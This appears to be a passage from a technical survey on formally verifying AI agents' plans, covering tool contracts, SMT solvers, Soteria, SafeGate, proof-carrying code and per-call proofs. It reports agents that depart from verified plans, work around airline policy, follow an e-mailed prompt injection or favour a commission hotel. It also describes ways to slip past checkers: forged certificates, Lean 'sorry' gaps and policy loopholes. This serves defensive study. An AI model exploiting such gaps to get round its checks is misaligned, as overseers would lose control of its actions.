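A tool contract consists of a precondition, which must hold when a program calls the tool, and a postcondition, which is then guaranteed to hold after the call. A checker tests a plan against these contracts by writing a verification condition for each call, a logical formula stating that the facts known at that point imply the tool's precondition. If the formula is true for all values of the variables, no run can break the contract at that call. The known facts include the branch conditions that CaMeLoT drops, so this method can prove R1, the rule that the program needs approval to isolate anything other than a workstation.

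### The condition for isolating a host

Let W(h) mean that host h is a workstation, and A(h) that a human has approved isolating h. The network-defence program then needs three contracts:

| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_role(h)`, returning `r` | none | if `r` is "workstation", then W(h) |
| `request_approval(h)`, returning `ok` | none | if `ok` is true, then A(h) |
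| `isolate_host(h)` | W(h) or A(h) | h has no connections, and all other hosts keep theirs |

The precondition of `isolate_host` is R1 in another form. At the first call to this tool, the checker knows what `look_up_role` promised and that the program has taken the workstation branch:

```
(role = "workstation" → W(host)) and role = "workstation"
    → W(host) or A(host)
```

The two facts on the first line give W(host), so the formula is true whatever the host and role are. The program reaches the second call only if the role is something else and `request_approval` has returned true:

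```
role ≠ "workstation" and (ok → A(host)) and ok
    → W(host) or A(host)
```

Here the facts imply A(host). Neither formula depends on the loop iteration or on which host the reader model returned, so the program satisfies R1 for any number of alerts.

Without the branch condition `role = "workstation"`, the first formula would be false for a server that nobody had approved. This is how CaMeLoT's false alarm arises. The method also rejects the plan that gets approval for one server and then isolates all of them, because approval for one host does not imply approval for another.

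R2, the limit of three isolations, depends on earlier rounds, so proving it requires a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every round. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists three things a verifier has to prove about an invariant: it holds at the start, each round preserves it, and it implies the desired result when the loop ends. For the version of the program that counts its isolations, let n be the true number of calls to `isolate_host`. A suitable invariant is "n = `isolated`, and `isolated` ≤ 3". Both numbers start at zero. A round can isolate a host only if `isolated` is below 3, and it then raises both numbers by one. When the loop ends, n is therefore at most 3, as R2 requires.

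Interval analysis can find such bounds by itself, but here a person or a model has to supply the invariant. Dantas and colleagues describe work in which the language model writes invariants along with the code. A wrong invariant from the planner model can cause a false alarm but not a wrong approval, because the verifier has to prove the invariant too.

### Proved, refuted or no answer

An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") proves these formulas. It combines a SAT solver with modules for numbers, equality and other kinds of data. The SAT solver chooses which elementary statements to treat as true, and the modules look for contradictions in that choice.

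Since the solver searches for values that make a formula true, the checker gives it the negation of the verification condition. "Unsatisfiable" means no such values exist, which proves the condition. "Satisfiable" means the solver has found a counterexample, such as an unapproved server. "Unknown" can mean that the solver's method is incomplete for this kind of formula or that the solver ran out of time or memory, according to *SMT Solver Outputs*, a page from the makers of the widely used solver cvc5. A sound checker has to reject a plan when the answer is "unknown".

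Solvers often answer "unknown" when a statement covers all values of a variable, because they must choose which values to try. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three statements: f(x+1) > f(x) for every x, f(0) > 0, and f(3) < 0. The contradiction appears once the solver substitutes 0, 1 and 2 for x. Without the last statement, the solver could keep substituting values forever, so solvers limit the length of such chains of substitutions. Cebeci and colleagues found that some solvers measured this length differently depending on search order, so a small change to the input could turn "unsatisfiable" into "unknown". Their correction, now part of the solver Z3, reduced such changes of outcome by 94% on a set of unstable formulas.

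Other causes of instability remain. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found significant differences in solving time between equivalent formulas in three software domains, and the differences were larger for formulas that took longer on average. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) shows a function for adding fractions that one version of the Dafny verifier accepts, but the proof fails if a programmer adds a variable that the function never uses. A checker could similarly accept one plan and reject another that does the same thing. The two formulas for `isolate_host` avoid the main difficulty because they contain no statement about all values, but rules about the order of calls usually contain one.

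Instability only causes false alarms, but a bug in the solver could let a dangerous plan through. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, all of which have to be trusted, and researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Their own solver, Sundance, has about 13,600 lines, and it backs every "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof that a separate program can check. Sundance solved 90.2% of a set of new test formulas within a minute, compared with 97.7% for Z3 when Z3 also had to produce proofs.

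### Wrong contracts

A correct solver still proves nothing useful from a false contract. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* gives an extreme case.

The example in this 2025 paper is a search function whose postcondition guarantees a position that cannot exist if the ends of the search range are adjacent. When another method calls the function with such a range, Dafny accepts an obviously false claim without a warning, because anything follows from a contradiction.

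The same thing could happen in the headquarters. Suppose that, under the contract of `look_up_role`, every role is "workstation" or "server", although the inventory also contains routers. A plan might request approval for servers and have a final `else` branch that isolates the host immediately. Under the contract, no run can reach that branch, so the facts there contradict each other and the checker accepts the isolation call. In a real run, the plan would isolate a router without approval.

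A contract can also be too weak. Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent's plan deletes every file matching `*.txt`, which satisfies the postcondition that the two files are gone. A frame condition prevents this by stating what must stay unchanged. The contract of `isolate_host` needs one too, because otherwise the tool could disconnect the whole network and still satisfy the postcondition.

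### Soteria's three checks

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, applies contracts and solvers to complete plans. A language model writes each plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes, called states, are stages of the task. Each edge can carry one tool call and a guard, a condition that must hold before the plan can follow the edge. Plans contain no cycles, so the loop over alerts would need the plan language's `for_each` action, which repeats an operation for every item in a list.

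One of their examples is an airline agent that cancels reservations. The policy requires the agent to check first that the passenger has not flown any of the flights. The planner model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was at most 24 hours ago, but the plan omits the required check for flown flights.

For each state s, the verifier computes a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the variables can have there. Every edge on the way adds its guard and the postcondition of its tool, and where edges meet, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". It then checks three things:

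1. **Contracts:** At every call, Σ(s) and the guard together must imply the tool's precondition. The two formulas for `isolate_host` have this form.
2. **Progress:** Some values must satisfy Σ(s) at every state before the end, since otherwise no run can get there. Σ(s) must also imply that at least one guard is true. A plan that cancels below 24 hours and refuses above 24 hours would get stuck at exactly 24.
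3. **Policy:** Every complete run must obey the rules about sequences of calls.

The first part of the progress check would also catch the plan that isolates routers if its `else` branch led to a separate state.

For the policy check, the verifier keeps a step counter, a log of calls with their arguments and results, and a note of which tools' results contributed to each variable. These records exist only in the proof. The rule about flown flights requires every cancellation in the log to have an earlier flight check for the same reservation with the result "true". The verifier tests this at every point where the plan can end. The faulty plan has a cancellation in its log but no flight check, so the test fails and the planner model receives a message naming the broken rule.

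R1 would fit this format well. Every isolation would need either an earlier lookup showing that the host is a workstation or an earlier approval for the same host with the answer "yes". R3 fits too, since the verifier can require that every ticket in the log is later closed or escalated, though this covers only runs that end.

Soteria translates the plan and all three checks into Dafny, which generates the verification conditions and passes them to Z3. According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier must prove every precondition at the point of the call. If a proof fails, the planner model can revise the plan, up to eight times in the main experiments.

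A plan may also call a language model to make a judgement, such as which flights to choose from a list. The plan states a postcondition for the answer, for instance that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the postcondition holds, and software tests it during the run. The network-defence program could treat its reader model the same way, using the inventory lookup as the test.

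### Procedures verified in advance

Soteria's planner model can use a library of sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation or paying a refund. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and Soteria verifies the sub-plan beforehand. When a new plan uses a sub-plan, the verifier treats it like a tool and relies only on its contract.

He et al. tested the effect of the library of sub-plans on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation with a customer. With the library, 65 of 68 planning turns produced a fully verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The share of turns that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%, and the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which the model could fix more easily than structural errors.

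Sub-plans would also help with military certification, because assessors could examine procedures in advance, such as "get approval for a server, isolate it and record the result". Each new plan would then need checking only for how it combines approved procedures.

### Results on 207 tasks

The main experiment used 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 office and file-handling tasks from a benchmark called Toolathlon. He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unprotected agent and three agents with run-time guardrails. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the success rate of the best of the four alternatives, followed by Soteria's:

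| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of the 12 combinations. The largest gain in success, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, came partly from better guidance. Without a plan, the model often gathered all the information about an order and then passed the customer to a human. It called the necessary tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change, compared with 100% under Soteria.

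He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". The Toolathlon results do not fully support this. Ignoring rule violations, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of those tasks without a guardrail, while Soteria completed 18.6%. Soteria's advantage over other guardrails may also be smaller than it appears in the table. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a run-time monitor. The confidence intervals overlapped. AgentSpec followed the rules in 91.2% of tasks.

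The perfect compliance score measures compliance with the rules as He and colleagues formalised them. One unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that the customer could cancel it, a workaround that the airline's policy does not permit. The formal rule accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup shows a business-class reservation. An agent that upgraded the reservation and then looked it up again would satisfy that rule.

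### Why verification alone achieved little

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. Compliance here is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule:

| Configuration | Compliance, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations | Compliance, Gemini 3 Flash | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 13 | 54% | 27 |
| With verification | 80% | 10 | 56% | 24 |
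| With sub-plans as well | 80% | 12 | 58% | 22 |
| With the run-time monitor as well | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Verification improved compliance by three tasks out of 50 for one model and by one task for the other, which could be chance. The monitor, which tests each proposed call against the contracts and rules before the tool runs, eliminated the remaining violations.

One reason is that Soteria sometimes continued with a plan it had only partly verified. The other is that a language model carries out the plan. Soteria gives this executor model a flowchart of the remaining steps, but the model can still call any tool at any time, so it may skip a check that the verified plan contains.

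The second reason seems to matter more. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in ten of the 50 tasks. If only about three planning turns lacked a fully verified plan, as in the sub-plan experiment, those turns could explain the broken rules in at most about three of those tasks. In the others, the model probably departed from a verified plan.

CaMeL's interpreter does not allow such departures, because it makes only the calls in the program. A proof about the program therefore applies to every run, as long as the contracts are true and the interpreter is correct. So the weak effect of verification in Soteria is evidence against letting a language model carry out a verified plan, not against verifying control programs.

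Soteria has a strict mode that comes close to such an interpreter. It runs only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point, so it does not need the monitor. In one example, the model tries to cancel a reservation before checking whether any of its flights have been flown. The system refuses and lists the permitted call, which the model then makes. This makes strict mode less flexible. If a customer also asks to see a second reservation and the plan has no step for this, the system blocks the harmless lookup. He and colleagues recommend strict mode for high-stakes work, but their experiments used the more permissive mode, so the results do not show how many tasks strict mode would complete.

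Another approach is to verify the monitor itself. In Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues' *VeriGuard* (2025), a language model writes a policy function, and a verifier proves before the agent starts that the function satisfies its own pre- and postconditions. The function then checks each action the agent proposes, so one proof covers many requests. However, a language model also fills in the function's arguments from the agent's data during the run, so a correct function can still approve an action based on wrong information. An interpreter can instead take the arguments directly from the program's variables.

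### Partly verified plans and irreversible actions

When the planner model runs out of revisions, Soteria's permissive mode uses the plan for which it could prove the most rules. It warns the executor model about the unproven rules and relies on the monitor to enforce them. This may be reasonable for an airline, which can often correct a mistake by rebooking the customer.

The monitor enforces rules such as R1 even when an action is irreversible, because it blocks a forbidden call before the tool runs. But it can't detect in advance that a later step will fail. Suppose a plan isolates the server that handles a headquarters' messages and then activates a backup. If the monitor blocks the second call because an approval is missing, the headquarters has no messaging, even though no forbidden call ran. Duties such as R3 are also a problem because the monitor can detect only at the end of the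 task that the plan has left a ticket open.

A plan that includes an irreversible action should therefore run only if the checker has proved all the rules, or if a human has seen which ones remain unproven and accepts the risk. In the sub-plan experiment, this requirement would have stopped 3 of 68 planning turns with the library of procedures and 22 of 60 without it. A headquarters may need a good library to enforce the requirement in practice.

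*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system for household robots designed to reject a command if the planner still has no acceptable plan after a set number of repairs. Checks before execution are especially valuable for robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary software usually comes with quick tests, whereas a physical test takes time on a robot or a simulator.

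SafeGate first has a language model list the hazards of a command such as "carry hot coffee to a child". Software matches each hazard to a human-written template, and SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or request more information. For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold at every step, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions must never become true. Before the robot moves, a verifier steps through the plan symbolically, tracking facts such as what the robot is holding and how close it is to people, and uses the Z3 solver to help test the conditions.

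In tests with 230 commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. These figures cover only the decision whether to authorise a command, which comes before any plan exists. Obi and colleagues tested the plan check on a real robot and describe the results as useful, but give no numbers. The plan check also depends on the first step, because the contract contains no condition for a hazard that the language model overlooked.

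During execution, SafeGate rechecks the same conditions and stops the robot at the first violation. It then blocks all further actions so that the planner cannot override the stop. This suits a kitchen robot that can stand still, but a drone in flight would still have to land, so its contract would need to specify a safe way to do so.

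## Proof-carrying code

Anyone who relies on a solver to approve plans has to trust all of its code, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines for Z3 and cvc5. Proof-carrying code avoids this by requiring the supplier of a program to include a proof that the program obeys the policy. The recipient only checks the proof. Because a wrong proof fails the check, the recipient does not have to trust the software that found it or the supplier, who may be careless or hostile.

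### How a program carries its proof

Necula and Lee designed the method for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Applications run faster if some of their code runs inside the kernel, but a mistake there can corrupt the whole machine. In their design, the kernel's developers publish a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that turns any program into a verification condition, the logical rules that a proof may use, and a precondition describing the state in which the kernel will start the program. The program's producer computes the verification condition, proves it, and sends the proof with the machine code. The kernel recomputes the condition from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.

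The second computation protects against tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the condition normally changes and the original proof no longer matches it. Any altered code that still passes also obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker assurance, because it only shows who supplied the program, and a trusted supplier can sign an unsafe one.

One example of proof-carrying code is a seven-instruction program that updates an entry in a kernel table. Each entry has a tag and a data word, and the program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The verification condition is that the program may read both words and, if the tag is not zero, may write the data. The precondition grants these permissions, but the program adds 8 to the tag's address and later subtracts 8 to read the tag, so the proof needs the rule a + 8 − 8 = a. In a 64-bit register, numbers wrap around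 to zero after the largest value, so the rule holds only if a is a valid register value, which must be proved first.

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a typed language in which each statement corresponds to a type, and an expression has that type only if it is a valid proof of the statement. Checking a proof therefore means type checking it, and their checker was about five pages of C.

### The packet-filter experiment

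A packet filter is a small program that selects which incoming network packets an application should receive. Necula and Lee wrote four of them in assembly language. Their policy allowed a filter to read the packet, to read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory, and to jump only forward, which rules out loops.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
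|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. Necula and Lee called their theorem prover "admittedly a toy". It sometimes could not continue until a programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic.

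Once accepted, the filters ran without safety checks and were about ten times as fast as standard filters, which the kernel interpreted and checked at every memory access. The filter for TCP packets made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the researchers' network. A control program usually runs only once, so it would never make up for its checking time this way. Proof-carrying code is attractive for agents because the check happens before any tool acts and the checker can be small.

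### Why checking is faster than finding

A prover has to choose which rule to apply next and to which values, and most choices don't contribute to a proof. The finished proof records only the choices that worked. For example, the earlier statements that f(x+1) > f(x) for every x, f(0) > 0, and f(3) < 0 contradict each other. A proof of this lists 0, 1 and 2 as the values to substitute for x, so the checker only has to confirm that f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0.

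These verification conditions are written in first-order logic, and no prover can settle every statement in that logic. Necula and Lee point out that the producer can make a difficult proof easier by adding a run-time check to the program. In the network-defence program with a counter, the test `isolated < 3` makes R2, the limit of three isolations, easier to prove.

Checking is fast only if the proof is reasonably short. In principle, a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if it contains a long series of conditionals. Loop invariants help because they divide the program into pieces that the producer can prove separately. Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to automatic proofs.

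Another advantage, mentioned in Necula's 1997 follow-up paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, is that the producer can do the slow work of finding a proof once, in advance, however often the program runs. Control programs lose this advantage because the search for a proof can't start until the request has arrived and the planner model has written the plan, so the officer has to wait for the search. The search can at least run on a separate, faster machine, which the headquarters would not need to trust.

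### A certificate of 33 steps

Two research projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, have applied proof-carrying code to Linux. Both keep the kernel's eBPF verifier and use a certificate, meaning a machine-checkable proof, only where the verifier's analysis fails. In BCF, the kernel pauses its analysis and sends what it could not prove to the solver cvc5, which runs outside the kernel and returns a certificate. In Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier beforehand and packages the certificates with the program. According to Cai and colleagues, these projects have let the verifier accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

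Their example is the program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, which the verifier rejects because its intervals allow the second record to end as late as byte 1600. If the first record takes up u bytes, the second starts at u and has at most 800 − u bytes. The kernel asks whether any values satisfy this formula:

```
0 ≤ u ≤ 800  and  end > 800,    where end = start + (800 − u)
```

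If none do, the second record cannot run past the buffer. The certificate proves this in 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The steps do the following:

| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 3–22 | start = u, after removing conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers |
| 1–2 and 23–24 | end = u + (800 − u) = 800 |
| 0 and 25–29 | "end > 800" is false, because 800 is not greater than 800 |
| 30–31 | the formula requires "end > 800" |
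| 32 | contradiction |

Each step lists one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it builds on. For instance, step 24 combines end = u + (800 + −u), from step 23, with u + (800 + −u) = 800, from step 1, to get end = 800. The checker only has to confirm that the right side of the first equation matches the left side of the second. The proof never uses the bounds on u, because u cancels out.

### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

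BCF's checker consists of about 5,000 lines of C inside the kernel. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe it formally, they found 13 bugs of four kinds:

- **Unchecked steps (1 bug):** The checker accepted the conclusions of certain steps without checking them.
- **Unsound rules (6):** Some rules allowed false conclusions.
- **Missing checks (4):** The checker applied rules to inputs for which they were not meant, or followed invalid pointers.
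- **Memory errors (2):** The checker itself could access memory incorrectly.

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the certificates for 361 real program files, and one of the 33 steps in the buffer proof was unchecked. Some of the unsound rules were correct for ordinary integers but not for machine numbers that wrap around, the same problem that Necula and Lee had avoided with their condition on a + 8 − 8 = a. A proof checker that accepts one false conclusion can be made to accept any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. Cai and colleagues confirmed that a kernel with this checker accepted forged certificates, which could have let unsafe programs in.

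The replacement, Keel, was proved correct in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The theorems establish three properties for every possible certificate, including malicious ones.

The first is soundness, which means that Keel accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula. Cai and colleagues proved for each of the 50 rules that if the steps it uses follow from the formula, so does its conclusion. By induction, every line of an accepted certificate follows from the formula. The last line is "false", so no values satisfy the formula.

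Keel is also memory-safe. It never accesses memory incorrectly, and it releases all the memory it reserves, even if the kernel refuses a request for more halfway through.

Finally, Keel's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input. Without this limit, an attacker could block the kernel with a small certificate that takes extremely long to check. Keel sets time and memory budgets proportional to the input size, deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. This could cause a false alarm but never a wrong approval, and it did not happen with any of the 1,891 certificates in the tests.

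The proofs did not make the checker less useful. Keel gave the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files that Cai and colleagues tested, and was slightly faster overall.

Moving the search for proofs out of the kernel thus makes the trusted computing base smaller but every remaining line more critical. BCF removed the solver from the trusted base, but a few thousand unverified lines were enough to undo the protection. Even with Keel, people still have to trust the C compiler, the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, a 268-line program that prints Keel as C code, and the eBPF verifier's choice of what must be proved. A system for control programs would similarly depend on its interpreter, its tool contracts and the software that turns a plan into verification conditions. If that software left out a condition, the checker would correctly verify a proof of the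 wrong statement.

### A certificate for the limit of three isolations

The network-defence program with a counter needs a much shorter certificate than the buffer program. It isolates a host only if `isolated < 3`, and adds one to `isolated` afterwards. To check R2, the checker adds its own variable, n, which starts at zero and goes up by one at every call to `isolate_host`. The planner model cannot change n. R2 then becomes the precondition n < 3 for `isolate_host`.

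The certificate has to supply a loop invariant, and "n = `isolated`" is enough. From the plan and this invariant, the checker generates four conditions:

```
Start:             0 = 0
Call:              n = isolated and isolated < 3  →  n < 3
After isolating:   n = isolated  →  n + 1 = isolated + 1
Without isolating: n = isolated  →  n = isolated
```

The proof of the second condition replaces `isolated` with n in `isolated < 3`, and the third follows by adding one to both sides. The other two conditions follow directly. Because the checker tests R2 at the call itself, the result also covers runs that never finish, such as one where `request_approval` waits forever.

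If the planner model left out the counter increment, the third condition would be "n = `isolated` → n + 1 = `isolated`", which is false. The planner could try another invariant, but no certificate could pass a sound checker, because the program breaks R2 when there are four approved hosts. The planner also could not reuse the certificate from a correct plan, because the checker derives the conditions from the plan about to run.

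For a rule this simple, a certificate has little advantage over interval analysis, which needs no help from the planner model. Certificates are more useful if the policy is too complicated for automatic methods, or if certifiers want to examine a checker a few pages long instead of a full solver.

### Plans with proofs

Meijer proposed in 2025 that an agent should have to prove its planned actions safe before carrying them out. He compared such proofs to the security features of banknotes, which are hard to produce but easy to check. Meijer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on a conference talk, credits the idea to research on proof-carrying code and gives a small example in Lean.

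The example's plan language has three constructs, which read a file, delete a file, or finish with an answer. The policy, `NoDeletion`, provides one rule for building proofs about plans that finish and another for plans that read a file and then continue safely. It has no rule for deletion, so no plan that deletes a file can have a proof. What a plan does after reading a file may depend on the contents, which aren't known in advance, so the proof has to show that the rest of the plan is safe for every possible text. The interpreter accepts only a plan paired with such a proof.

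Searching the program for the delete command would enforce this policy just as well, because a restricted language makes every tool call visible. But the same construction could express rules such as R1, which depends on what the program has learned about the host. The article acknowledges that the proof would not help if the interpreter secretly deleted files while reading them.

The planner model does not have to write the proof itself. Another talk, Meijer's *Return of the Theorem* (2026), suggests checking plans against formalised business rules with an SMT solver. But the solver then becomes part of the trusted computing base again unless it also produces certificates.

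### A proof for every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each tool call instead of one for the whole plan. The agent can read each result before choosing its next call. Every call goes through a trusted program called the Airlock, which works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and only then runs the tool.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The call fails because the hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking respects the contract. When the agent later follows an e-mailed instruction to send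 the passport to another address, that call also fails because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock blocks both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

The required statement depends on a model of the tool, D(i, s, s′), which describes every state s′ that could arise during a call with input i from state s. If C is the contract and v is what the agent can see, the agent has to prove this for every state s:

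```
View(s) = v and C(s)  →  there is an s′ with D(i, s, s′), and
                         every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C(s′)
```

The call must therefore be safe in every state that the agent cannot rule out, both while it runs and when it ends. The requirement that some s′ exists is needed because the claim about "every s′" would be vacuously true for a call that the model did not cover, and the agent could get that call approved without showing anything about its effects.

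Finding a proof takes time, and the situation may change in the meantime. Ciliberto and colleagues solve this by running a control routine while the agent works. The proof must still be valid after a stated number of control steps, and then it expires. This would matter in a headquarters under attack, where a host's role or an approval could change while the agent searches for a proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, whatever the agent does, under four assumptions:

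- The proof checker is sound.
- The tool models include every state that can really occur.
- The control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent, so the same assurance covers a new or compromised AI model. The assumption about tool models is the hardest to justify. A real `isolate_host` might cut off a second machine that shares the same switch port, and if the tool model left this out, the agent could prove a harmful call safe.

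R2 is easier to prove for a single call than for a complete program. If the contract limits the number of isolations to three and the agent can see that there have been two, it only has to prove that 2 + 1 ≤ 3, without a loop invariant. But a run-time monitor could make this comparison without any proof, so proofs for single calls are worth the effort mainly for rules that a monitor cannot decide when the call is made.

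The disadvantage, as with a run-time monitor, is that earlier calls have already taken effect when the agent gets stuck. A proof of the whole plan would have revealed the problem before the first call. R3, the duty to close or escalate every ticket, is also hard to enforce one call at a time. The travel contract handles a similar problem with a 30-day deadline, after which the Airlock ends the contract and returns the money it holds for the agency's fee. In the headquarters, the control routine could escalate every ticket still open after a set time.

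### What language models can prove

In 1996, the main objection to the method was that proofs were hard to find. Language models have made that objection much weaker. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop Keel's proofs in Lean. The proof that the C code behaves like the Lean version is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of the time and memory limits adds another 12,863. The researchers chose the design and the theorems, and the models helped write both the checker and the proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues also point to another researcher's substantial proof of a compiler's correctness, developed with a language model in Rocq, a system similar to Lean.

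These proofs are far longer than any that a ten-line control program would need. However, experts directed the work, without the time pressure of an attack. The results are strong evidence that models can write difficult proofs, but not that a model can find a proof for every new plan within seconds and without help. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open how often agents would find the required proofs in time and at an acceptable cost.

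A model's mistakes do not endanger soundness, as long as the proof's assumptions are also checked. In Lean, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof, and a proof can rely on added axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A model could use either to get a plan approved. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore requires each certificate to pass a second check as well as Lean's own. The second check rejects any certificate that has a gap or uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones and those the system's designers have declared.

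### Valid proofs of weak policies

Better provers cannot fix a policy that permits too much. Koomullil tested certificates for an agent's file operations in a sandbox, using preconditions and postconditions that Lean checked before each action. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, short of his 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The remaining unsafe actions were allowed because the conditions did not cover them. The logs showed which clauses were missing, which makes the policy easier to repair, but only after an unsafe action has got through.

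Ciliberto and colleagues describe a similar failure in a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could prove every call correct and still book a useless trip. Before the parties sign, they suggest having a language model look for such cases by constructing outcomes that satisfy the contract and asking whether anyone would want them.

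The certificate for the network-defence program has a gap of this kind. It proves that one program isolates at most three hosts, but R2 sets that limit for the whole request. If the agent answers one request with two programs in sequence, both can have valid certificates and together they can isolate six hosts. To prevent this, the checker would have to start n at the number of hosts already isolated for that request, which it can get from the interpreter's log. The second program would then need a new certificate, and if the first had already isolated three hosts, no program that isolates another could have a valid one.

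## Writing the rules that plans are checked against

A checker can only compare a plan with rules that somebody has already written down precisely. For a control program, these are the standing policies for all requests, the contracts of the tools and the requirements of the request itself. Different people write them, and they have very different amounts of time:

| Rules | Example in the headquarters | Natural author | When |
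|---|---|---|---|
| Standing policy | R1: approval before isolating anything but a workstation | The commander's staff and a legal adviser | Before the agent enters service, and whenever orders change |
| Tool contract | `isolate_host` cuts off the named host and no other | The tool's developers | When they build or change the tool |
| Requirements of the request | Isolate `ws-14` and `ws-22` | The officer, in ordinary language, which software then translates | Moments before the plan runs |

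He et al. distinguish contracts from policies by how many calls a rule covers. A contract covers one call, such as the rule that a payment tool must be called with a positive amount and a valid payment method. A policy relates several calls, such as an airline's rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

A plan has to satisfy every rule, so a requirement taken from the request can add a restriction but can't remove one. If an officer tells the agent to skip the approval, R1 still applies. Anything the agent reads during the task can't remove a restriction either. In the security model of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and outside content cannot loosen it.

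### The frame condition

Meijer's deletion example shows how a rule can be correct and still leave out something essential. The user wants only `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` gone, but the plan `delete_file("*.txt")`, which deletes every text file, satisfies the obvious postconditions:

```
delete_file(pattern):  no file that matches the pattern exists
the request:           foo.txt and bar.txt do not exist
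```

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this kind of gap in 1969 as the frame problem. Closing it here takes one frame condition for the tool and another for the request. If F is the set of files before the run and F′ the set afterwards, the two frame conditions are:

```
delete_file(pattern):  f does not match the pattern  →  (f ∈ F′ ↔ f ∈ F)
the request:           f is neither foo.txt nor bar.txt  →  (f ∈ F′ ↔ f ∈ F)
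```

The checker needs a frame condition for both the tool and the request if it is to reject the `*.txt` plan and accept one that deletes the two files one by one. Meijer gives only the tool's condition and concludes that the `*.txt` plan then fails. With that condition alone, the plan still passes, because it changes only files that match the pattern and the request has no condition on files other than the two to be deleted. If only the request has a frame condition, the checker rejects both plans, because nothing in the tool's contract prevents the deletion of `foo.txt` from removing a third file.

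Councilman and colleagues use sets to describe the general problem. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and S the set of programs that satisfy the formal specification. A checker can test only whether a program belongs to S. Because users leave out details, S normally contains programs that are not in U, such as the one that deletes all text files.

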